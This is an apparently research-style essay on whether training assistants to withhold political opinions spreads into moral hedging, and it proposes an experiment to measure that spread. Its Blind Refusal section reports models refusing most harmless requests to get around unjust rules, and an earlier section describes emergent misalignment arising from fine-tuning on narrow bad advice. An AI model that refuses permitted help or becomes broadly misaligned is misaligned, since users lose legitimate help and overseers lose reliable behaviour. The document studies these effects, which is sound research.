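Tam's results also suggest that a hedging model might still have a moral judgment to give. Several earlier studies found that language models lean left when they have to agree or disagree with political statements, while Tam's model gave balanced answers when it could write freely. Tam points out that these findings are compatible, because a forced choice leaves no room for balance.

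Moral hedging could work in the same way. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) computed a direction by subtracting average activations for unacceptable versions of statements from those for acceptable versions. Adding this direction was enough to change the judgments of 14 models. The direction affects which verdict a model gives, but this result doesn't show whether the model would volunteer one.

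A model could represent cheating a customer as clearly unacceptable and still answer with a list of perspectives. Researchers would need one direction that separates "wrong" from "not wrong" and another that separates stating a verdict from withholding it, because a change in either could make the model's answers less clear.

### Personas as directions

The persona selection model would predict that political training shifts the assistant towards a broadly evasive character. Researchers can look for such a shift with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. To find the vector for a trait, they instruct the model to show the trait, then instruct it not to, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first.

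Zeng and colleagues did this for 53 traits in two open models. None was political neutrality or a habit of withholding opinions. The closest were assertiveness, a directive stance (telling people what to do) and epistemic humility (being open about the limits of one's knowledge). Both models showed strong epistemic humility without steering, but the researchers tested it only in conversations like those a patient might have with a clinician.

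They also found that steering had little effect on traits a model already showed by default. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, for example, were already strong in both models. This would complicate a test of political reticence, because most assistants already withhold political opinions. Adding a direction for reticence might change nothing on political questions even if the direction were correct, so researchers would have to subtract it and see whether the assistant started giving opinions.

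The evidence that a persona can carry a narrow lesson into other subjects is better when the lesson is harmful. In 2025, OpenAI researchers identified a feature in GPT-4o they called a "toxic persona". It became more active after narrow training on bad answers, and steering the model along it could increase or reduce emergent misalignment. A feature for an impartial or evasive persona might similarly spread political reticence to other subjects, but the toxic persona feature is not evidence that one exists.

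### Where the default assistant lies

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three larger open models can play. They instructed each model to act as 275 different roles, from reviewer to ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model answering as itself, the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average minus the average for all the fully played roles.

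Some of the characters and traits closest to the default assistant sound politically reticent:

| Model | Close to the default assistant | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Synthesizer, witness; moderate, calm | Zealot, fool; petty, zealous |
| Qwen 3 32B | Moderator, facilitator; earnest, generous | Pirate, comedian; flippant, impulsive |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Interpreter, reviewer; diplomatic, patient | Zealot, narcissist; sarcastic, petty |

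A moderator keeps a discussion fair and doesn't decide who is right. If the default assistant is partly built from such characters, it might naturally treat a moral question as a debate to moderate. Gemma represented the main differences between characters in nearly the same way before and after it was trained as an assistant, so training may have selected a moderator-like character that the model could already represent.

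But the table also contains a reviewer, whose job is to give verdicts. Evaluators and examiners also lay near the assistant's end of the main dimension along which the characters varied. A calm, diplomatic person may be willing to say that theft is wrong, so the default assistant's position fits both an impartial professional and someone who avoids questions out of timidity.

The questions in this study could help tell the two apart. One, "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", has a fairly clear moral answer. Researchers could count how often the default assistant condemns the behaviour and compare its answers with those of the moderator and the reviewer. They could then repeat the count after training the model to withhold political opinions.

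### Removing a persona during training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether broad misalignment needs a persona representation to form. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

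Nadaf did this in four unrelated subject areas and found that the resulting sets of directions, called subspaces, overlapped far more than random ones would. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice, with and without the persona subspace:

| Condition during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
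| Nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from the activations | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from the activations | 27.5% |

Adding the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction produced no misaligned answers. Together, these results are strong evidence that a persona representation caused the narrow training to affect this model's answers on other subjects. Removing the subspace after the harmful training was much less effective, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment.

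The intervention had a serious drawback: the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. Adherence to that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero on Nadaf's measure. Some fall is expected, because the measure is built to drop when answers improve across the board, but the result leaves open whether the method can separate a narrow lesson from its broad effects. If someone removed an "evasive" subspace while training an assistant to withhold political opinions, the assistant might keep condemning the cheat but start endorsing candidates.

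Nadaf's results also complicate the earlier finding that training on insecure code has little effect when the code serves an educational purpose. Versions of Nadaf's model trained on educational insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for versions trained on ordinary insecure code. The expected difference appeared only in the direction of the first training update. So giving a model a better reason for political reticence may not always improve its behaviour, even if the reason affects how the model begins to learn.

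### The comparison nobody has made

To find out whether political reticence and moral hedging share a representation, researchers would need to compute a direction for each:

*p* = mean activation when the model withholds a political opinion − mean when it states one

*m* = mean activation when the model gives no moral verdict − mean when it gives one

They could then calculate the cosine between *p* and *m*. The questions for *p* would be partisan, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and those for *m* would be settled, such as whether it is wrong to cheat a blind customer. Each question would appear on both sides of its subtraction, so its subject cancels out. Each direction would have its own baseline, as in Son and colleagues' work.

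Researchers would first need some answers in which the model states a political opinion and others in which it withholds one. Assistants rarely state partisan opinions unprompted, so researchers would have to instruct the model to state or withhold its view. The direction computed from these answers might then represent the instruction rather than the withholding. To check, researchers could recompute the direction using differently worded instructions, and again using prewritten answers with no instruction.

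Format is another likely source of error, because political and moral hedges both tend to be long and list several views. This could make *p* and *m* similar even if the reasons for withholding were unrelated. Researchers could compute a third direction from harmless questions, such as how to cook a steak, by comparing answers that list methods with answers that recommend one. They could then remove that direction from both *p* and *m* before comparing them.

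The researchers would next add *p* while the model answers settled moral questions, count how often it gives a verdict, and then make it choose between "wrong" and "not wrong". Strong steering along almost any refusal direction can make a model refuse everything, so they should start with weak steering and include ordinary factual questions as a check.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* and *m* are similar, and adding *p* reduces moral verdicts but not factual answers | The model withholds opinions and verdicts in a shared way, so spillover is plausible |
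| *p* and *m* are similar only until the list-making direction is removed | The two share a format |
| *p* and *m* differ, but adding *p* still reduces moral verdicts | They have separate representations that feed into a common way of withholding |
| *p* and *m* differ, and adding *p* leaves moral verdicts unchanged | Political reticence is probably separate in this model |
| Adding *p* changes the forced choice from "wrong" to "not wrong" | The direction affects the judgment itself as well as the willingness to state it |

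Even the first result would show only that spillover could happen. To test whether training causes it, researchers could give settled moral questions to the two copies from the controlled experiment, subtract the factual copy's average activation from the reticent copy's, and measure how far the difference points along *m*. A shift towards *m*, together with fewer verdicts, would be good evidence that the political training had changed the model's moral answers. Researchers should repeat the test on models from several developers, because Frank found that two directions could be almost unrelated in one company's model and nearly identical in another's.

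## Deployed models: does moral hedging follow politics or difficulty?

If training assistants to withhold political opinions also makes them hedge on moral questions, we should see this in the assistants people already use. Which questions they hedge on matters more than how often they hedge, because developers want them to hedge about abortion but not about the blind customer.

Sorting questions by political salience and moral difficulty gives a four-cell grid. The placements are approximate because people disagree about what counts as controversial, and they fit the present-day United States better than other times and places.

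| | Low moral difficulty | High moral difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High political salience | Is it wrong to throw away the other side's ballots? Is it wrong to threaten a politician's children? | Should abortion be legal? Should the country admit more refugees? |
| Low political salience | Is it wrong to cheat a blind customer? Is it wrong to take credit for a colleague's work? | Which of two patients should receive a kidney? Should you tell a dying friend about her husband's affair? |

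Three explanations of a model's behaviour predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Ballots | Abortion | Blind customer | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover onto anything that sounds political | Hedges | Hedges | Gives a verdict | Gives a verdict |
| General non-committal persona | Hedges | Hedges | Hedges | Hedges |
| Good judgment | Gives a verdict | Hedges | Gives a verdict | Hedges |

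All three explanations predict that a model will hedge about abortion, so we can't use its answers on that topic to choose between them. Hedging about ballots would be evidence against the good judgment explanation, and only the general persona explanation predicts hedging about the blind customer.

Five studies fill parts of this grid. They use different formats, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

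### Human rights and the groups that claim them

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models whether particular groups should have particular rights, for example whether Kurds should have the right to be free from slavery. They wrote 23 questions from the civil and political articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and repeated each one for 205 national and ethnic groups. The models answered in their own words, and two models graded the answers: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini, the latter also one of the seven tested. An answer counted as hedged only if both graders agreed.

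Javed and colleagues' definition of hedging includes answers that affirm the right but also mention an opposing view, unless they mention it only to refute it. The researchers separately counted answers that did not affirm the right at all, which is closer to abstention.

| Model | Groups with at least one hedged answer | Groups with at least one answer that did not affirm the right |
|---|---|---|
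| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

These percentages count a group if even one of its 23 answers was hedged, which can make hedging look more common than it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for about 59 groups, and no group in the study received more than six hedged answers from any one model. Gemini's overall rate must have been between about 1% and 8% of answers, and most of its hedged answers still affirmed the right. That is far below the 69% that Fisher and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the models and the wording both differ, so the gap doesn't prove that models improved.

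None of the seven models hedged about slavery or torture for any group, in more than 1,400 answers on slavery alone. They hedged most about the right to take part in elections, and relatively often about property and protest. They were least likely to affirm the right to return to one's country. Javed and colleagues take this ranking as a sign that the models reflect real-world politics more than human rights law, which treats all these rights as inseparable.

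All of these questions seem to have low moral difficulty, because the Declaration grants the rights to everyone. The hedging was concentrated on rights that people fight over politically, as we would expect if political reticence spilled over onto questions that sound political. But some of the questions are harder than they seem. A question about the right to return, unlike one about slavery, may involve a real dispute over who belongs to a country. One model gave a plain yes when asked whether members of a stateless minority should have the right to return to their country. When asked the same about people from another country, it wrote a section of arguments against, citing national security and disputed citizenship.

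A change of wording provides better evidence that political associations matter. When Javed and colleagues added "Given their history" to the start of each question, every model hedged more. A group's history has no bearing on whether its members may be tortured or enslaved, but the phrase brings to mind conflicts the group has been part of.

Javed and colleagues also conclude that the particular group mattered more than whether it was stateless or lived in a conflict zone. They measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no outcome such as hedging,

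*V* = √(χ² / *n*)

where *n* is the number of answers and χ² measures how far the hedging rates differ between categories. *V* was above 0.2 for the group in every model, but mostly below 0.1 for conflict and statelessness.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. If hedging were unrelated to the group, χ² would still average about 204, one less than the number of groups. With 4,738 answers, that gives a *V* of √(204/4,738) ≈ 0.21 by chance, compared with about 0.03 for a handful of conflict categories. Most of the models were therefore close to the chance level for groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.31, was clearly above it, so at least in that model the name of the group affected how much it hedged.

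### Claude Opus 4 and contested politics

Questions such as abortion can show whether a model withholds political opinions at all. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They turned each debate into a choice between two positions and put it to five models 90 times, using six neutral wordings that told the model to pick a side. They tested four more models on ten of the issues.

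Only Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, refused often. The other models failed to choose 0.2% of the time on average. On 19 issues, Claude Opus 4 failed to choose in more than 30% of its answers. The rate was 83.3% for gun control, 76.7% for American socialism, 74.4% for slavery reparations, 68.9% for sanctuary cities and 37.8% for abortion.

Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to behave this way. Anthropic's published trait about opinions makes this more plausible, because it lists guns and abortion among the topics to avoid. Its references to immigration and social justice could also cover sanctuary cities and reparations.

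Opus 4 did take sides on some other political controversies. On the death penalty, the five models together chose a position in 99.3% of their answers. Even if all the remaining answers came from Opus 4, it failed to choose less than 4% of the time. The same calculation gives at most about 2% for medical aid in dying. Both questions are morally hard and politically contested, but neither is among the topics named in Anthropic's trait. A model that had learned to avoid judgment, or even just politics, should have failed to choose more often on the death penalty.

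Opus 4's refusals also disappeared when the prompt included arguments about the issue, even when each side had the same number. Perhaps the model treated a bare question as a request for its own opinion, and a question with arguments as a request to assess them. Whatever the reason, its refusals depended on how the question was set up, whereas a general reluctance to commit would presumably have persisted when both sides were presented.

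Two features of the design limit these results. A text search identified the choices, so any reply in which it found no clear A or B counted as a refusal. The prompts also required a choice, and a model that picks A when it has to choose might give a balanced answer to the same question in conversation. Opus 4.1, the next version, refused only 5% of requests in Paired Prompts, where many tasks don't ask for the model's own view.

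### Hard choices that parties don't fight over

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that earlier studies had put to people. Each question described two patients by their age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and asked which should receive the only available kidney. One version offered a third option, flipping a coin.

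People chose the coin in nearly all the scenarios, at fairly similar rates. The models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though much less than people did. The researchers also tried other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", but the models rarely used them.

The models chose a patient even though they were allowed to leave the decision to a coin flip, had a respectable reason to do so, and faced a question that didn't involve party politics. A general non-committal persona should have led them to choose the coin. The good-judgment explanation has the same problem, because it predicts hesitation over exactly this kind of dilemma. However, the models had to reply in a set format, so they may be less decisive when someone asks them about organ donation in ordinary conversation.

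Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that hesitated most over kidneys, was also tested in *MILLSTONE*, where it almost never refused to take a political side. If political reticence spilled over into moral judgment, we would expect a model that hesitates on moral questions to hesitate on political ones too, although a single model can't establish much.

The kidney researchers then tried to teach four open models indecision by fine-tuning them on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had sometimes flipped a coin instead of picking a patient. Before this, the models never flipped the coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

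Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, since people flipped the coin in different cases. But learning to abstain was easier for the models than learning when to do so. A developer who trains a model to hold back only on contested politics could run into the same problem. The kidney study can't show how far such a habit would spread to other topics, because the researchers trained and tested the models on kidney dilemmas.

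### One dilemma, with and without a label

Comparing abortion with kidneys changes the subject as well as its political salience. *Moral Safety in LLMs* comes closer to changing one thing at a time. It uses 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. Three people judged the dilemmas and agreed only modestly on what to do, so many were at least moderately hard.

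In one condition, the prompt gave the race and gender of the people involved with an explicit label such as "woman, Hispanic". In another, the model had to work these out from a logic puzzle. The dilemma and the identities stayed the same. Race and gender are politically sensitive, so the label makes a question look more political without making it morally harder.

Gemma 2 9B's abstention rate fell from 99.2% to 3.4% or less when a puzzle hid the label, but the question didn't ask for a moral verdict. It asked whether a particular person could be the one described in the story, such as the friend who bullies students. Refusing to match a Hispanic woman to that description may just be a clumsy way of avoiding stereotypes.

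The researchers also asked which option someone should choose if a particular person were the one in the story. This is a moral choice, and the results were different:

| Model | No valid choice, label stated | No valid choice, label hidden in a puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 91.3% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 3.8% to 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.4% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 9.4% |
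| Ten other models | 0.2% or less | 0.0% |

Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, is the most striking case. It almost always abstained when the prompt stated the race or gender label and almost never when a puzzle hid it. It also gave valid answers to at least 97 of the 100 dilemmas when nobody's race or gender came up, so it could choose between the options and abstained because the label was stated.

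This is good evidence that a politically sensitive cue can cause moral abstention even when the difficulty of the question stays fixed. It is weaker evidence that training models to withhold political opinions has this effect. Developers also train models not to treat people differently because of their race, and the researchers think models associate explicit labels with fairness tests. A model could therefore learn to avoid questions about race without learning to withhold opinions about elections.

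Most of the models didn't react like this. Ten of the 14 nearly always made a choice, with or without the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the more recent models, did the opposite, giving more invalid answers on hard puzzles. Any reply other than the permitted words counted as an abstention, so some of those answers may have been formatting errors after a long puzzle.

Of the models here, Gemma 2 9B seems closest to abstaining from moral judgment in general. In two versions of the test that mentioned no race or gender, it apparently gave a valid choice in both for only 9 of the 100 dilemmas. It answered more often when the prompt spelled out the consequences of each option. This small 2024 model therefore often declined ordinary moral choices with no political content, but the reason is unknown.

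### Refusing to help with bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested more recent models in 18 configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, though several of these already have successors. In each of 1,290 invented cases, a user asked for help getting around a rule. Some rules were sound and served as controls. The others did not deserve to be obeyed, because the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had an excellent reason to break it.

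The cases were meant to be easy. One obsolete rule was a 1996 ban on satellite dishes that was written for dishes six feet wide but now covered ones the size of a laptop. An automated check rejected any case in which a politically moderate person could plausibly defend the rule. These cases therefore belong in the low-difficulty column of the grid, and the authorities in them range from military juntas to landlords.

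The models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with bad rules. This figure includes deflections, in which the model offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but did not enable the user to do what they had asked about. Excluding requests that needed information that could itself be dangerous, the models still declined 59.6% of the time. They declined about 96% of the time when the rules were good, so they distinguished somewhat between good rules and bad ones.

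Models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules, and in more than half of the cases where they refused to help. Human reviewers thought the grading model defined discussion too loosely, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, many models apparently recognised the problem with the rule and still refused.

The study measured whether models helped the user, not what moral judgments they stated, so this result is not direct evidence of a gap between having a moral judgment and stating it, even though it looks like one. A model could call the dish rule ridiculous and still decline to help the user hide a dish, or it could help without saying what it thought of the rule.

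Still, the political content of the requests doesn't explain the refusals. Models declined more than 60% of the time for most combinations of authority and defect, including those involving landlords and housing associations. They helped most often, 32.9% of the time, when the authority was illegitimate, a category that includes curfews under a junta. When the rule was sound but the user had a good reason to break it, they helped only 22.7% of the time. If the models had mainly been avoiding politics, they should have helped users break a landlord's rules more often than a junta's.

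The differences between companies also suggest another cause. GPT-5.4 models helped users evade bad rules in 7.7% to 10.8% of cases. Grok 4 did so in 58.0%, but it also helped users evade sound rules in 33.5%, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling the two apart. Pattison and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training that treats all rule-breaking alike. If they are right, training models to refuse harmful requests has also made them refuse harmless ones. That makes it more plausible that training them to withhold political opinions could also make them withhold moral judgment, but it also means that an assistant may seem timid for reasons unrelated to politics.

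### Which explanation fits

A general non-committal persona fits these results worst. If training had made the assistants reluctant to judge anything, they should have sometimes wavered over slavery and used the coin more often, and Claude Opus 4 should have had trouble with the death penalty as well as guns. Gemma 2 9B is a possible exception, but most of the other models took sides easily on some subjects and held back on others.

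Neither of the other explanations fits all the results. Spillover onto political-sounding questions could explain the hedging about elections and the effect of racial labels, but not why Opus 4 readily took sides on assisted dying. The firm answers about slavery could reflect good judgment, but that wouldn't explain the firm answers about kidneys. The models' hedging seems to depend on narrower triggers, such as a particular topic, the name of a group or how the prompt asks for a choice. A deployed assistant's hedging may therefore consist of several habits with different causes.

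A weaker form of the persona explanation is still possible. Political training might make an assistant slightly more evasive everywhere, enough that it gives a list of perspectives instead of a verdict one time in fifty. Forced-choice questions would miss such a change, and so would comparisons between models that already differ in many ways. The grid also has almost no evidence in the blind customer's cell, because none of the five studies asked for a free-text verdict on an ordinary, settled wrong between private individuals.

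### Why the cause stays hidden

Even a complete grid could not show that training models to withhold political opinions caused the hedging, because nobody outside the companies can compare Claude Opus 4 with a copy that lacked that training. Comparing it with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the cause, since the two models also differ in their pre-training data, size, written traits and the people who rated their answers. Javed and colleagues suggest that models may hedge because training rewards answers that many different raters find harmless, but they didn't test this. Such training would make a model cautious about both elections and moral questions, without either kind of caution causing the other.

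Testing more models would not remove this problem. Suppose that across 50 assistants, those that refused to discuss candidates also gave fewer verdicts about theft. Political training might not be the cause, because companies that worry about political complaints probably worry about other complaints too, and may train for caution on every subject. Comparing successive versions of one assistant is not much better, since developers usually change many things between releases.

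A lack of hedging is also ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to say clearly that slavery is wrong, and a company that gives such an instruction may also train for it. Political training could then make a model hedge on moral questions, while separate training restores firm answers in the cases the company thought of. The models' perfect record on slavery and torture could mean that political training had no effect on moral questions, or that developers fixed the most embarrassing cases. A better test would use wrongs that developers are unlikely to have listed, such as short-changing a blind customer.

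## How to measure spread by distance from party politics

The controlled experiment would show whether political reticence spreads to settled moral questions. Researchers could measure how far it spreads by also asking each copy about other subjects, starting with elections and moving step by step away from party politics.

### Seven steps away from an election

| Step | Kind of question | Example |
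|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parties and candidates | Which party should win the next election? |
| 1 | Contested policy | Should taxes on the wealthy go up? |
| 2 | Moral questions that divide the parties | Is abortion wrong? |
| 3 | Hard moral questions that parties don't fight over | Which of these two patients should receive the kidney? |
| 4 | Settled questions in political vocabulary | Is it wrong to throw away the other party's ballots? |
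| 5 | Settled questions of private conduct | Is it wrong to cheat a blind customer? |
| 6 | Judgments of quality | Which of these two essays is better? |

The training examples would all come from step 0, and the test would use new questions at every step. Steps 3 and 4 could go in either order, and comparing them shows whether the model has learned to avoid moral difficulty or political salience. At step 6, one essay in each pair should be clearly better, so that a model has no good reason to decline.

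Before training, people from both parties should check the settled questions, and researchers should keep only those on which nearly everyone agrees. Researchers should also leave out questions about slavery and torture, which developers may have trained for specifically. It would also help to pair political questions with similar nonpolitical ones. For example, "Is it wrong to throw away the other party's ballots?" could go with "Is it wrong to throw away a rival's entry in a baking contest?"

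In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six deployed assistants on a shorter set of topics at different distances from party politics, including abortion, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing a view, so the reported refusal rates measure abstention.

| Assistant | Abortion | Nazism | Pineapple on pizza |
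|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The abortion and pizza figures come from users who had revealed nothing about themselves, while the Nazism figures cover all users. Claude's and Grok's reticence seems to stay within its topic. The last three assistants condemned Nazism but would not take a position on pizza, so abstention need not fall steadily as topics get further from party politics. However, the two AI graders often disagreed about those pizza answers, and DeepSeek's abstention rate fell to 6% when users had first described their own taste in pizza. The test questions should therefore come at the start of a conversation.

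### The spillover ratio

Let *A(k)* be the share of answers at step *k* that contain no verdict. The change in abstention that the political training causes is

*D(k)* = *A(k)* in the reticent copy − *A(k)* in the control copy

The spillover ratio compares this change with the change on the questions the training was meant to affect:

*S(k)* = *D(k)* / *D(0)*

Suppose the control copy abstains on 10% of questions about parties and the reticent copy on 90%, so *D(0)* is 80 percentage points. On settled questions worded in political vocabulary, the rates are 5% and 25%, so *D(4)* is 20 points. The spillover ratio is 20/80 = 0.25, which means that abstention rose a quarter as much on questions like the one about ballots as it did on questions about parties.

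The ratio lets researchers compare weak training with strong training, but they should also report *D(k)*. In this example, one in five users who ask whether it is wrong to throw away ballots does not get an answer that the control copy would have given.

The measure works badly if the original model already withholds its opinions. In Timoneda's study, Gemma abstained in all 900 of its answers about abortion, so further training could not have raised its abstention rate. Researchers would need to start with a model that answers partisan questions, or first fine-tune a model to answer them and make every copy from that model. If *D(0)* is still small, the ratio will be mostly noise. A similar problem can arise at step 3, because if a model already abstains on 70% of kidney questions, its rate can rise by only 30 percentage points.

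### Four kinds of training

| Copy | Training questions | Training replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Which party or candidate is better | Politely decline to take a side |
| Balanced answer | The same | Give each side's case and no verdict |
| Sport | Which team or player is better | Half decline, half give each side's case |
| Ordinary | Factual questions about parties and candidates | Answer directly |

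Each copy would get the same number of examples. The ordinary copy controls for the side effects of fine-tuning. Its replies should include short and long ones, since refusals tend to be shorter than balanced answers.

The sport copy tests whether the spread depends on the withheld opinions being political. If a model that has learned not to pick a favourite team also stops condemning the cheat, any training in withholding opinions might have the same effect. Because *D(0)* might be close to zero for this copy, researchers would divide by the rise in its abstention on sports questions instead.

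An experiment in the opposite direction suggests that training a model on sports preferences can change its political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using just under 100 examples each. Both copies then answered many of nine political questions differently from the original model. But their answers were mostly similar to each other, and neither copy moved clearly to the left or right.

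Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions in general, since the original model tended to deny having any. If so, teaching a model to withhold opinions about sport might make it more reserved on other topics. But the copies had also become less coherent, so the change may have been partly noise. One explained its rating on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Graders in the proposed experiment should count nonsense separately, so that they don't mistake incoherence for caution.

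### A public method for making the copies

Researchers outside the large companies can now do character training themselves. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released code, data and trained models for a method with three stages:

1. Researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
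2. A larger model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the second model prefer the first model's answers.
3. The newly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and then trains on them.

They used this method to train 11 personas into each of three small models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. To measure the effect, they had a model choose one of two traits and show it in a conversation without naming it. Another model then guessed the trait from the answer. They ranked about 150 traits across 25,000 such choices. Training strengthened the traits in the constitution and weakened opposite ones that the constitution did not mention. This is a reason to expect some spread from a trait like "I keep my political opinions to myself",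 although all 11 personas were meant to apply to every topic.

The method needs changes before it can test spillover. Some prompts in the second stage are general, and a larger model following a constitution about reticence might hedge on those too. The smaller model would then learn moral hedging directly from its training examples. The third stage has a similar risk, because a model writing freely about its values may discuss right and wrong. Researchers should restrict the second stage to step 0 questions, search the data for moral questions, and test each copy before and after the third stage. If hedging about the blind customer appears only after the third stage, the model's own descriptions of its character probably helped spread it.

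One test that needs no new training is to put moral questions to the "remorseful" assistant, one of the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained. It is timid, apologises too much and constantly seeks reassurance, so it resembles the evasive character that causes spillover on the persona account. If even this assistant readily says that cheating a blind customer is wrong, timidity alone is probably not enough to produce moral hedging.

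### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Steps at which abstention rises | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rule tied to party politics | 0 and 1, perhaps 2 | The sport copy withholds only on sport |
| Reaction to political vocabulary | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | The model hedges about ballots but not about the baking contest |
| Reaction to moral difficulty | 0 to 3 | The model hedges about kidneys but not about ballots |
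| Spread by degrees | All, but less with distance | *S(4)* is larger than *S(5)* |
| Evasive persona | All, including essays | Curt refusals spread more than full, balanced answers |
| Broad rule that is easy to learn | All, including essays | Refusals, balanced answers and sport spread about equally |
| Side effect of fine-tuning | None, compared with the control | The ordinary copy abstains more than the original model |

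Only comparing kinds of training can tell an evasive persona from a broad rule, and even that comparison could mislead. A copy trained on balanced answers may just have learned to write lists, and would then list perspectives on any question that allows one. Asking for a one-sentence answer would show whether the copy can still give a verdict when a list won't fit.

### How many answers the test needs

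A large effect would be obvious from a few dozen answers, but a small one could easily pass for chance. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two abstention rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of answers needed from each copy is

*n* = (1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)))² / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

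For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives (0.917 + 0.392)² / 0.05² ≈ 685.

| Rise in abstention | Answers needed from each copy |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 10% to 15% | about 685 |
| 1% to 3% | about 770 |

The last row is for an assistant that replaces a verdict with a list in one more answer out of every fifty. With 685 answers from each copy at each step, the spillover ratio of 0.25 in the earlier example would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.05.

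The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but 685 answers to only 20 questions are not. Repeated answers within one conversation are not independent either, so Timoneda recalculated every result with the answers grouped by conversation. Ideally, each step would have 685 different questions, and every copy would answer the same 685.

The order of the examples and other random settings also affect the result of fine-tuning, so a difference between two copies might come from chance alone, however many questions they answer. Training five copies of each kind would show how much copies of the same kind vary. The whole experiment would then need 7 × 685 × 4 × 5 = 95,900 answers, which small models can easily produce.

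Testing seven steps separately would also give about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers should therefore name one main test before they start, and step 5 is the obvious choice.

### Grading verdicts and hedges

Graders should record refusals, lists of views, expressions of uncertainty and verdicts separately, because a single scale from one side of an issue to the other can hide the differences between them. On Timoneda's abortion scale, where 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases, scoring refusals as 5 gave Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averages for the same group never exceeded 4.7.

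*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures how confident an answer sounds by counting words:

net stance = 100 × (confident words − uncertain words) / total words

That study's confident words include "clearly" and "certainly", and its uncertain words include "perhaps", "might" and "seems". It ignores a word if any of the three words before it is a negation such as "not". The score measures tone fairly well, but not whether an answer gives a verdict. "Some people stress honesty, others weigh the harm" scores zero because it contains no word from either list. "It may depend on the details, but this is certainly theft" condemns the cheat, but it also scores zero because "may" and "certainly" cancel out.

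AI graders can read for meaning, but they are least reliable at judging whether a model has committed to a decision, which is the distinction that matters most here. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had models state in their own words what they would do in moral dilemmas, and had graders from two model families record each decision. Both graders counted 22,471 answers as committed, and they never recorded opposite decisions for them. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a decision.

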